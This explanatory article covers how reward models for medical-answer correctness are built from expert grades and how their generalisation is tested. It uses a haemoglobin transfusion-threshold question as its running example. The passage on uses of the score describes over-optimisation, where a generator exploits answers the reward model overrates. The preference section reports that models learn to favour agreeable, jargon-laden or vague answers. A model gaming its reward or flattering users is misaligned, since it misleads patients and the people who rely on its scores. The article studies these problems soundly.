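# Reward models trained on expert-graded answers: how they are built and how their generalisation is tested

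## What a reward model for answer correctness is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. If researchers train it on answers that experts have marked right or wrong, the score estimates how likely an expert would be to call a new answer correct. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Reward models that estimate correctness are also called "verifiers" or "outcome reward models". They are useful because they can score thousands of answers without an expert reading any of them.

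### Question, answer and score

The answers come from a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts each token from all the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The prompt is the text a user supplies to start it off, such as a question. The model picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperatures near zero, the same prompt tends to give the same answer every time. At high temperatures, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, so its answers vary more and contain more errors. A generator is the language model, together with its settings, that produces the answers being assessed.

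*Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework* (Giuffrè, You and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to thirteen questions about upper gastrointestinal bleeding, which is bleeding from the oesophagus, stomach or duodenum. One of these questions, which serves as the example throughout, is at what haemoglobin level a doctor should transfuse red blood cells to a patient who arrives with such a bleed. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and American laboratories report it in grams per decilitre (g/dL). The two answers below are invented, but their scores are the ones Giuffrè and colleagues use to illustrate an accurate and an inaccurate answer.

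| Answer | Expert grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse when haemoglobin falls below 7 g/dL. A threshold of 8 g/dL is reasonable in patients with cardiovascular disease, and patients with low blood pressure may need blood earlier. | Correct | 0.98 |
| Transfuse every patient whose haemoglobin falls below 9 g/dL. | Incorrect | 0.02 |

The correct answer follows the American College of Gastroenterology's guidance, *ACG Clinical Guideline* (Laine, Barkun and colleagues, 2021). The incorrect answer is an understandable mistake. In the main trial behind the guideline, doctors used a transfusion threshold of either 7 or 9 g/dL for 899 patients, and 5% of the 7 g/dL group died within 45 days, compared with 9% of the 9 g/dL group. Both answers sound fluent and confident, so a scorer that responds only to style will not distinguish them.

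A reward model is a function *r* = *R*<sub>θ</sub>(question, answer), where θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of this form and allows extra inputs, such as a reference answer written or approved by an expert. The model of Giuffrè and colleagues takes only the question and the answer, and outputs a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.98 is therefore an estimated 98% chance that a grader would mark the answer as good, not the share of the answer that is true.

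"Correct" here also means correct by some standard. The American College's recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence rated low-quality in the guideline itself. A correspondent in the *Letters to the Editor* of the American Academy of Family Physicians cites a 2019 update of an international guideline that sets the threshold at 8 g/dL for all patients. Two competent doctors could therefore give opposite grades to the answer "8 g/dL for everyone", and a reward model will reproduce whichever standard its graders applied.

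### Correctness and preference

The most common reward models learn which answers people prefer, rather than which are correct. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, in their opinion, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The standard formula, called the Bradley-Terry model and described by Lambert, gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

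The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Such a model can rank two answers, but no particular score means that an answer is acceptable. Suppose two answers both give the wrong transfusion threshold, one 9 g/dL and the other 10. A rater will still pick one as better, and the record won't show that both are wrong.

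A preference also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. A combined score may suit poems, but for a transfusion threshold everything except correctness is a distraction. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a model may favour longer or more polite answers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises research that found a preference for length, lists, bold text, links, emojis and agreement with the user's views.

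Raters are responsible for only part of this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of four preference-trained reward models with those of people. The models favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did, so training introduced or enlarged this bias. They favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, a preference they learned from their raters.

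Preference and correctness overlap, but only partly. In an experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations and their final answers, and a language model separately rated how correct the answers were. The annotators called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness rating 41 times, or 72%. This figure is rough, because the sample is small and some of the 16 disagreements may be the rating model's mistakes, but it suggests that people fairly often prefer the less correct answer.

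Graders can record correctness and preference separately. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test collection for reward models that handle images as well as text, annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and made a separate comparison of the pair. Preference data can also carry information about correctness. In mathematics, as Lambert notes, developers can build a preference pair from a correct and an incorrect solution, with the correct one marked as preferred. Whether data record correctness therefore depends on the question that the grader, or the program standing in for one, answered, rather than on the format of the data.

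Lambert traces models that learn correctness directly to the paper that introduced GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In that paper, verifiers learned to label a solution as correct or incorrect. The term "outcome reward model" dates from 2022.

### Answer keys and prompted judges

A trained reward model may be unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses three such checks: comparing the answer character by character with an answer key, testing whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and running generated code on test cases. Checks like these take little compute and give the same result every time.

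They also miss a lot. In *StudyBench* (2026), a rule-based checker went through 6,720 attempts at textbook sub-problems and accepted 739. A language model then examined the rejected attempts and found another 1,753 equivalent to the key, often because the answer used a different notation. The rules had recognised about 30% of the answers that the whole procedure counted as correct. (The calculation assumes that the rules never accepted a wrong answer, and it takes the language model's verdicts as true.)

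Clinical prose is even harder to check automatically. A program that looks for "7 g/dL" would reject the equivalent "70 g/L" and accept a sentence advising against 7 g/dL. *RSIMed* (2026), a method for training medical language models, treats exact matching as too strict on its own and gives it a fifth of the weight in its scoring formula.

A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to grade answers but has not been trained on the experts' grades. *CompassVerifier* (2025) separates two tasks that such a judge can do. If the judge is given a known correct answer, it only has to decide whether the two texts agree. Otherwise it has to rely on the medicine or mathematics it learned in training, and nothing ensures that it applies the same standard as the experts.

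Experts and a language model can grade even short statements differently. *Fine-grained evaluation of a domain-specific Q&A dataset* gives examples from haemophilia care that two experts and the language model GPT-4o all graded. Both experts marked one answer, that gene therapy will not yet end phenotypic testing, as incorrect, but GPT-4o marked it correct. On another answer, about a drug that distorts a laboratory test, the experts disagreed and GPT-4o agreed with one of them. These are selected examples, so they show that such disagreements occur but not how often.

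Papers differ on what counts as a reward model. Liu and colleagues include prompted judges as one type. *CompassVerifier* mentions small verifiers trained on GPT-4o's output, which learn their standard from another model. A reward model trained on expert grades learns its standard from the experts. This is its advantage over a prompted judge, but it also means that someone must collect the grades first.

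### Why experts cannot grade everything

In Giuffrè and colleagues' study, the generators answered 40 multiple-choice questions with a letter, which anyone with the answer key can mark. The 13 open questions needed specialists to grade them. An answer counted as accurate only if it contained no inaccuracy, addressed the question directly and covered all the question's critical aspects. An answer of "7 g/dL" might fail the last criterion because it leaves out patients with heart disease. Deciding which aspects are critical takes medical judgement, so comparing the answer with a stored phrase is not enough.

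That judgement takes a lot of expert time. For one part of the study, six generators answered the thirteen questions repeatedly at eleven temperatures, which produced 8,580 answers. Four medical experts independently graded every answer, for a total of more than 34,000 readings to cover thirteen questions on one condition. A medical assistant in daily use, by contrast, would receive new questions every hour.

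The usual solution is to have experts grade a sample and train a model on their grades to grade the rest. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, took this approach, citing limited time and resources. Six experts rated 500 multiple-choice questions on five clinical criteria, and a reward model trained on their ratings rated the other 15,500. The experts saw about 3% of the questions, and the value of the remaining ratings depended on how well the model generalised from theirs.

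### What people do with the score

A reward model can be used to rank systems. For example, a hospital choosing between several language models could ask each the same questions and compare their average scores. Giuffrè and colleagues ranked 27 configurations automatically, but they did this by measuring how closely the text resembled answers by senior guideline authors. They used the reward model only to judge single answers.

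A second use is to filter answers. The operator can discard any answer that scores below a cut-off, or have the generator produce several answers to a question and pass on only the highest-scoring one. This second method is called rejection sampling or best-of-*n*, and Giuffrè and colleagues ran it mainly with five candidates per question. Liu and colleagues describe using the score to select machine-written solutions for a training set.

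The score can also serve as the reward for training a generator with reinforcement learning. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) built a reward model called ClinRM for this purpose. During training, ClinRM graded a small language model's psychiatric answers against a reference answer, so psychiatrists did not have to annotate each response.

The same error rate can be harmless in one of these uses and serious in another. A ranking of systems can stay accurate despite many errors on single answers, as long as those errors affect all systems equally. A filter needs accurate scores for individual answers, or at least scores that identify the best candidate. Training is the most demanding use because it steers the generator towards whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates. Too much training against the score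 leads to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

### Generalisation

A reward model generalises to the extent that its scores agree with expert grades on material that was absent from its training. Agreement on the training material proves little. A model trained on several hundred graded answers to the haemoglobin question could score them well by tracking what the guideline recommends. It could do about as well by rewarding any answer that contains "7 g/dL", or by recognising the style of a generator that is usually right. These methods give similar scores on the haemoglobin question but different scores on a question about when to restart a blood thinner after a bleed.

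A reward model's score adds nothing when an expert has already graded the answer. People rely on the score for answers that no expert has graded or will grade, so if it is wrong, no grade exists to expose the error. This is awkward for human oversight of AI systems, because all the direct evidence about the reward model comes from graded answers.

New material may differ from the training material in its answers, questions, generators or even its whole subject area. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that many reward models still struggle when the subject, difficulty or format changes. Giuffrè and colleagues say they cannot promise that their model would generalise to entirely different clinical questions.

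To estimate generalisation, researchers divide the graded answers into three sets before training. The model learns from the training set. Researchers hold back the validation set and use it to choose between versions of the model, such as versions trained for different lengths of time. They use the test set only once, after the choice is final, to estimate how the chosen version performs. The validation set can't provide this estimate because the version that scores highest out of twenty, for example, is likely to have done so partly by luck on those particular answers.

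Medical papers often use "validation" for what machine-learning researchers would call a test. Giuffrè and colleagues trained their model on 7,150 graded answers, then reported an "internal validation" on 1,430 answers from another generator and an "external validation" on 1,430 from yet another. The training and validation answers were all to the same thirteen questions, so the validations tested generalisation to new generators but not to new questions.

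However the data are split, each set measures only how well the model agrees with the grades. If the graders consistently approved a threshold of 9 g/dL, a model that had learned to approve it would be marked correct on those answers, even if the threshold were wrong.

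## Collecting the experts' grades

Because a reward model takes its standard from the experts' grades, the people who collect them decide much of its quality before training starts.

### Questions and generators

The questions should resemble those that people will later ask. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Chinese physicians write 2,500 cases from their own practice or adapt them from anonymised records. It excluded easy cases, defined as those on which language models' answers met more than half of the grading criteria. Excluding them keeps a test difficult for strong systems but lowers the base rate (the share of answers that are correct) below what a hospital would see in ordinary use.

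A question also needs enough detail for experts to grade answers to it. The best evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians judged whether language models' responses met given criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A grader who reads about "a patient with a bleed" has to guess whether that patient has heart disease, and two graders may guess differently. Adding the missing fact is an easy improvement, although these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

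The mistakes in the training data depend on which generators are used. If 8% of a strong generator's answers are wrong, 1,000 graded answers will include only about 80 errors. Weaker generators and higher temperatures produce more errors, but a reward model trained on crude mistakes may not detect subtle ones. It also helps if every generator answers every question. If one generator answered the easy questions and another the hard ones, a reward model could score well just by recognising their writing styles. Bologna and colleagues paired each question with answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a physician.

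### What counts as correct

The bleeding study combined accuracy, responsiveness and completeness in one grade, so the grade doesn't show which requirement an answer failed. Bologna and colleagues had physicians grade three dimensions separately: correctness (agreement with current medical knowledge), relevance to the question, and whether the answer communicates risks. Separate grades take longer, but researchers can combine them later to suit the application.

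Completeness is the hardest requirement to set. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers against 30 criteria per case. The average answer met 10.19 of them. Requiring a correct answer to cover everything on an expert's list would therefore fail most practising doctors. Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average as their threshold and gave models credit only from the tenth criterion upwards.

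### Measuring agreement

Researchers check whether a definition is workable by having two experts grade the same answers independently. Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both. It can look high just because most answers are correct. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall rates of "correct" but assigned the grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 answers.

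| | Mostly correct answers | Half correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say correct | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Both say incorrect | 5 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each grader calls 90 answers correct, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Of the 15 answers that at least one grader marked wrong, both marked only five wrong. The low kappa therefore reflects a real problem, because a reward model needs to learn about errors and these graders mostly disagree about what counts as one.

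Kappa becomes unstable when one grade dominates. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, asked pairs of clinicians whether errors planted in medical answers could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. For 81 answers containing a directly wrong fact or instruction, the clinicians agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.29 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.57) because 87% of their verdicts were "yes". Raw agreement, kappa and the base rate are best reported together.

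### Grading answers or sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they grade whole answers or single sentences. Three of six physicians graded each of 300 question-answer pairs, made from 100 questions with three answers each. In one condition they rated the whole answer, and in the other up to six of its sentences, one at a time. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that random grades would be spread evenly across the categories and so does not fall when most answers are correct.

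Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement on whether an answer communicates risks was poor in both cases, at 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the grades. These differences probably arise because a factual error is usually in one sentence, while relevance depends on the whole answer and a missing warning can't be marked in any one sentence. The high figure for correctness may not show that the physicians agreed on errors, because they rated nearly all the answers correct. Randolph's kappa would be 0.80 for both sets in the table above, including the one whose graders rarely agreed on errors.

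Grading six sentences took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for a whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that grading only three sentences took about as long as grading a whole answer and gave ratings that correlated above 0.8 with the six-sentence ratings. This shortcut suits comparisons between systems but not training labels. If one sentence in a seven-sentence answer is wrong, a random three will miss it 4/7 of the time, so 57% of such answers would enter the training set as correct.

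Graders also favoured different writers under the two methods. The physicians' own answers, which were shorter than the models', averaged 0.78 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistake length for quality. Alternatively, whole-answer graders may have marked the short answers down for omissions, which a sentence grader can't see. Either way, a reward model trained on whole-answer grades could learn to favour longer answers.

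### HealthBench's rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, much like a marking scheme for a mathematical proof. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

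An invented rubric for the haemoglobin question gives 7 points for the 7 g/dL threshold, 4 for the exception for heart disease and 3 for mentioning low blood pressure, and deducts 8 for recommending transfusion for everyone below 9 g/dL. The full correct answer would score 14/14, "7 g/dL" alone would score 7/14, and the incorrect answer would score −8/14.

With rubrics, experts write grading criteria instead of reading answers. In HealthBench (OpenAI, 2025), a language model then decides which criteria each response meets. The model can grade any number of answers to a question once the rubric for it exists, but each new question needs a new rubric. A reward model trained on the resulting grades would not need a rubric to score answers to new questions.

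HealthBench's developers checked the model grader against physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. The developers measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the criteria actually met that the grader marks as "met". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 random examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians, and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

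GPT-4.1 thus agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but the physicians' own agreement was modest. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of their verdicts were "met", which gives a kappa of about 0.36. The check also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, so it provides little evidence about criteria written for a single conversation, such as a transfusion threshold. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on rubrics that included many case-specific criteria, and found a macro-F1 between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on which model wrote the answers. The groups agreed least on answers that were broadly plausible but left details such as emergency thresholds and medication limits implicit.

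### What rubrics miss

Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer gets worse. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model plant a single error in a copy of each suitable answer, and had GPT-4.1 grade both versions with the original rubric. Across 1,921 pairs, the two versions got the same score 57.7% of the time. The original scored higher in 31.1% of pairs and the version with the planted error in 11.2%. Counting ties as half, the scores ranked the better answer higher with a probability of 0.599, while chance would give 0.5. On HealthBench Professional, a related collection with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, 89.2% of pairs tied.

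The results depended heavily on the type of error. The probability was 0.85 for advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care and 0.77 for wrong treatments, but only 0.54 for wrong doses and 0.52 for wrong numerical thresholds. In the clinical review, every verdict on a dose or threshold error was that it could change the patient's care. A rubric with a criterion for the specific number would catch a threshold error such as changing 7 g/dL to 9 g/dL, but no physician can list every number that an answer might get wrong.

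Two remedies worked only partly. With an added criterion for each known type of error, the grader caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence but also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, particularly recent ones. Checking individual claims by web search flagged most of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the unaltered answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors.

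If all the training grades come from rubrics, two answers that are identical except that one gives a dangerous dose will often get the same grade, and those grades don't train the reward model to tell them apart. Telling graders to fail any answer containing an inaccuracy covers errors that nobody foresaw, but only if the graders notice them. It seems sensible to use both a rubric for the essential content and a separate question about whether anything else in the answer is wrong.

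### Graders, blinding and disagreements

Graders should not know who or what wrote an answer, because the name of a physician or a disliked model could sway them. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine hid the source of each medical summary, shuffled the order and let experts abstain outside their field. Four experts chose the better of two summaries or declared a tie. Even with blinding, all four agreed on only 19.2% of pairs, compared with about 4% if they had chosen at random. They were comparing overall quality, and experts may well agree more when grading correctness.

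Researchers need at least two graders per answer to measure disagreement, and a third to settle it by majority vote. Exactly two graded 94.1% of the HealthBench cases. If each of three graders errs independently 8% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, where *e* = 0.08, or about 1.8%. The third grader only needs to see answers on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when they agree. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, this takes about 2.2 grades per answer instead of three.

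The independence assumption does not fully hold, because some answers are hard for everyone to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Coaching graders to be equally strict would therefore probably achieve little. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, which could not be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

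When graders disagree, researchers can take a vote, ask a senior expert to decide, or use the fraction of graders who approved the answer as its label, so that an answer approved by three of four graders gets 0.75. Discarding contested answers is riskier, especially in a test set. Physicians tend to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones, so a test without contested answers is easier than the real task.

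### Random errors in the grades

Even careful grades contain mistakes, and these change the score that a reward model gets on a test. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. Assume that label errors are independent of the model's errors and equally likely for correct and incorrect answers. The model matches the label when both are right, with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Its measured accuracy is therefore

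*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a model's true accuracy is 95% and 8% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy *m* is 0.874 + 0.004, or about 88%. A perfect model would score 92%. Label error also multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the error rate, so a true gap of five points appears as 4.2. If *e* is known, the true accuracy is *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

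How often graders disagree gives an estimate of their error rate, *e*, because two independent graders with the same error rate disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement rate implies an error rate of about 13% per physician, if each case has a right answer. On that assumption, a perfect grader would match a single physician only 87% of the time. Under these assumptions, no model can score clearly above 1 − *e*. If one does, either the estimate of *e* is too high or the model has learned to make the same mistakes as the graders.

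### Systematic errors

Graders who share a mistaken belief make the same mistakes, so collecting more grades from them won't help. Suppose a panel misjudges every answer on one topic, which makes up 8% of the test, and the panel's grades serve as the answer key. A reward model that copies the panel scores 100%, although only 92% of its judgements are correct. It ranks above a model that follows the medical evidence and is always right, because that model scores 92%. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem, since the graders agree with each other even when they are wrong.

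Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, studied recurring errors in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its labels came from a language model that extracted facts and a script that computed the score, rather than from experts. A mistake in the script affects every patient it processes. At least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. The original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. When Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and another on recomputed ones, the second scored 13.5 points higher on cases that physicians had labelled.

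The researchers found the errors by recomputing the answers from scratch. Physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores, mostly without seeing either existing label. Their results matched the original labels 20% of the time and the recomputed ones 74%. These rates don't apply to the whole collection, because the researchers picked cases with large disagreements. Someone outside the original panel can check expert grades the same way, by regrading a sample against the current guideline without seeing the first grades.

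### Spending a fixed budget

Bologna and colleagues paid $25 an hour, and at that rate a grade for a whole answer costs about $1.66. A fixed grading budget can cover many answers to a few questions or a few answers to many questions.

A reward model's results on several answers to the same question tend to be correlated. If the model misunderstands transfusion thresholds, for example, it will probably misjudge many answers about them. Let *Q* be the number of questions, *n* the number of answers to each, *a* the model's accuracy, and ρ the correlation between its results on two answers to the same question. The variance of the measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *a*)/(*Qn*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. The *Qn* grades therefore measure accuracy only as precisely as *Qn*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent grades would. The table uses 1,300 grades and a ρ of 0.3, chosen for illustration.

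| Questions | Answers per question | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100 | 42 |
| 130 | 10 | 351 |
| 325 | 4 | 684 |
| 1,300 | 1 | 1,300 |

With thirteen questions, no number of answers could push the last column above 13/0.3, or about 43.

New questions also take time, because someone has to write them and perhaps a rubric. If a question takes *c*<sub>q</sub> to prepare and an answer takes *c*<sub>a</sub> to grade, the variance for a given total time is lowest with *n* = √[(*c*<sub>q</sub>/*c*<sub>a</sub>) × (1 − ρ)/ρ] answers per question. With 30 minutes per question, four minutes per answer and the same ρ, *n* is about four. If the questions already exist and need no rubric, *n* is one or two.

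The formula concerns measurement. For training, it helps to collect at least two answers per question, because when one is correct and another is incorrect, the model can't predict their grades from the topic alone.

A project can also spend its budget on more grades per answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested different ways to divide 100 to 50,000 ratings among items and raters. Statistical tests based on accuracy needed at least 2,500 ratings in total to detect a difference. Tests based on two other measures needed only 1,000, but with 40 to 100 ratings per item, which few medical projects could afford. When experts are scarce and grade answers as correct or incorrect, extra graders are most useful on the test set, because label errors there directly distort the reported accuracy.

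## Training a model to predict the grades

Each training example consists of a question, an answer and the experts' grade. Developers start from an existing language model, because a few thousand grades are far too few to train one from scratch.

### From language model to scorer

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide a language model into two parts. The backbone is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens into a list of numbers, the hidden representation *h*. The unembedding matrix converts *h* into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine how likely each token is to come next.

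To make a scorer, developers replace the unembedding matrix with a linear head, which is a list of weights *u* as long as *h*. The question and answer go in as one text, and the head multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the products:

*z* = *u*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … = *u* · *h*

The raw score *z* can be any number, and the function σ converts it to a probability *p* = σ(*z*). A raw score of 3.89 becomes 0.98, and −3.89 becomes 0.02. The head starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training adjusts the head and usually the backbone too. Giuffrè and colleagues built their grader from a small language model, OPT-350M.

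For grades of correct and incorrect, the usual loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the cross-entropy, which Liu and colleagues give as

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Only one of the two terms counts for each answer. The last column of the table gives *y* − *p*, which is the direction and strength of the push on the raw score.

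| Expert grade | Score *p* | Loss | Push on *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.40 |
| Incorrect | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Incorrect | 0.90 | 2.30 | −0.90 |

Each training step uses a small batch of examples, often 32, to calculate how each weight affects the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An incorrect answer scored 0.90 affects this adjustment 45 times as strongly as a correct one scored 0.98.

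Each step also changes the scores of answers outside the batch. If the backbone stays fixed, a step on one answer with representation *h* changes the raw score of another answer, with representation *h*′, by η(*y* − *p*)(*h* · *h*′), where η is the step size. Marking "transfuse everyone below 9 g/dL" as incorrect therefore lowers the score of every answer with a similar representation, including those no expert has read. These changes let the model generalise, but they also cause errors because *h* encodes tone and length as well as medical content.

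Averaged over many similar answers, cross-entropy is lowest when *p* equals the share that experts approve, so fractional grades such as 0.75 need no special treatment. A large imbalance between correct and incorrect answers causes more trouble. If 92% of answers are correct, a model can ignore their content, give every answer 0.92 and have an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives 0.5. Developers can give incorrect answers more weight in the loss, but the scores then no longer estimate the probability of approval.

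### Points, pairs and several criteria

Other kinds of grade need other losses.

| Method | Loss for one example | Grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | (*s* − *ŝ*)², for predicted points *s* and awarded points *ŝ* | Points on a scale |
| Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(*r*<sub>+</sub> − *r*<sub>−</sub>), for the scores of the better and worse answer | Pairs of answers to one question |
| Several heads | *L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> + …, one loss per criterion | A separate grade for each criterion |

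Regression uses more of the information in a marking scheme than a yes-or-no label does. The invented transfusion rubric, for example, gives "7 g/dL" alone half marks instead of failing it. But the total doesn't show how an answer earned it. A self-contradictory answer that earns all 14 points but loses 8 for recommending transfusion below 9 g/dL gets 0.43, close to the mark for an answer whose only fault is being short. Squared error also pulls predictions towards the average, so if one grader gives an answer 2 points and another gives it 8, the model learns to predict 5.

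The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between the raw scores of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. If the two scores are 3.89 and −3.89, the loss is 0.0004 when the correct answer has the higher score and 7.78 when it has the lower one. Anything that depends only on the question cancels out of the difference, so the model can't lower its loss by learning which topics generators usually get right. However, the method provides no cut-off between correct and incorrect answers, and it can't use the grades for a question whose answers all got the same grade, because they form no pairs. If 92% of answers are correct and each question has four, independent of one another, this happens for 0.92⁴ + 0.08⁴, or about 72%, of questions.

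Several heads can share one backbone, as in MedGUIDE's reward model, which has five. The answer "7 g/dL" might then score 0.97 for accuracy and 0.30 for completeness. If the application needs a single number, someone has to choose how much weight to give each score. Separate heads add little when the experts' grades for different criteria nearly always rise and fall together.

### Graders that write before they mark

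A generative grader keeps the unembedding matrix and outputs its grade as text. In the simplest version, described by Razin and colleagues, the input ends with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". The loss is −ln *P*(Yes) for a correct answer and −ln *P*(No) for an incorrect one, so training this version requires the same grades as training a linear head.

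A fuller version writes an assessment first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) splits the probability of the whole output into two factors. For a single answer, they are

*P*(assessment, verdict) = *P*(assessment) × *P*(verdict given assessment)

Both factors also depend on the question and answer. Training usually checks only the verdict, so a grader that rejected the 9 g/dL answer for not mentioning iron tablets would get full credit, even though its reason was bad and will mislead it on the next question. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also supervised the criteria that graders wrote and their judgement on each one. This improved their choices between pairs of answers at every model size tested, but it needs much richer data than grades alone. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier for mathematical proofs also writes an assessment before its mark.

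Having the grader write an assessment seems to help with unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues collected comparisons of generative and scalar graders built from the same language model, each choosing among up to 32 candidate answers. On a mathematics test outside the graders' training material, the chosen answer was right about 39% of the time with the scalar grader and 44.6% with the generative one. On graduate-level physics questions, the figures were about 64% and 73%. Step-by-step checking helps in these subjects, and the advantage may be smaller for a fact such as a transfusion threshold, which the grader has to recall rather than work out.

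Generative graders are slower than linear heads because they write a page of text instead of outputting a single number, and their scores are harder to use. In *RRC* (2026), generative graders ranked answers much better than scalar models trained on the same preferences, but using their token probabilities as rewards to train a generator gave only marginal improvements. Once a grader has written that the threshold is wrong, "No" is almost certain to follow, so the probability moves close to 0 or 1 however doubtful the assessment was. Sampling several assessments and averaging their verdicts gives a finer-grained score but takes several times as much compute.

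### Adding a reference answer

If the reference answer is part of the input, *R*(question, answer) becomes *R*(question, reference answer, answer). The losses stay the same, but the grader only has to compare two texts, like a prompted judge with an answer key. *Libra* (2025) prompts the grader to treat the reference as authoritative and check whether the final answer means the same thing.

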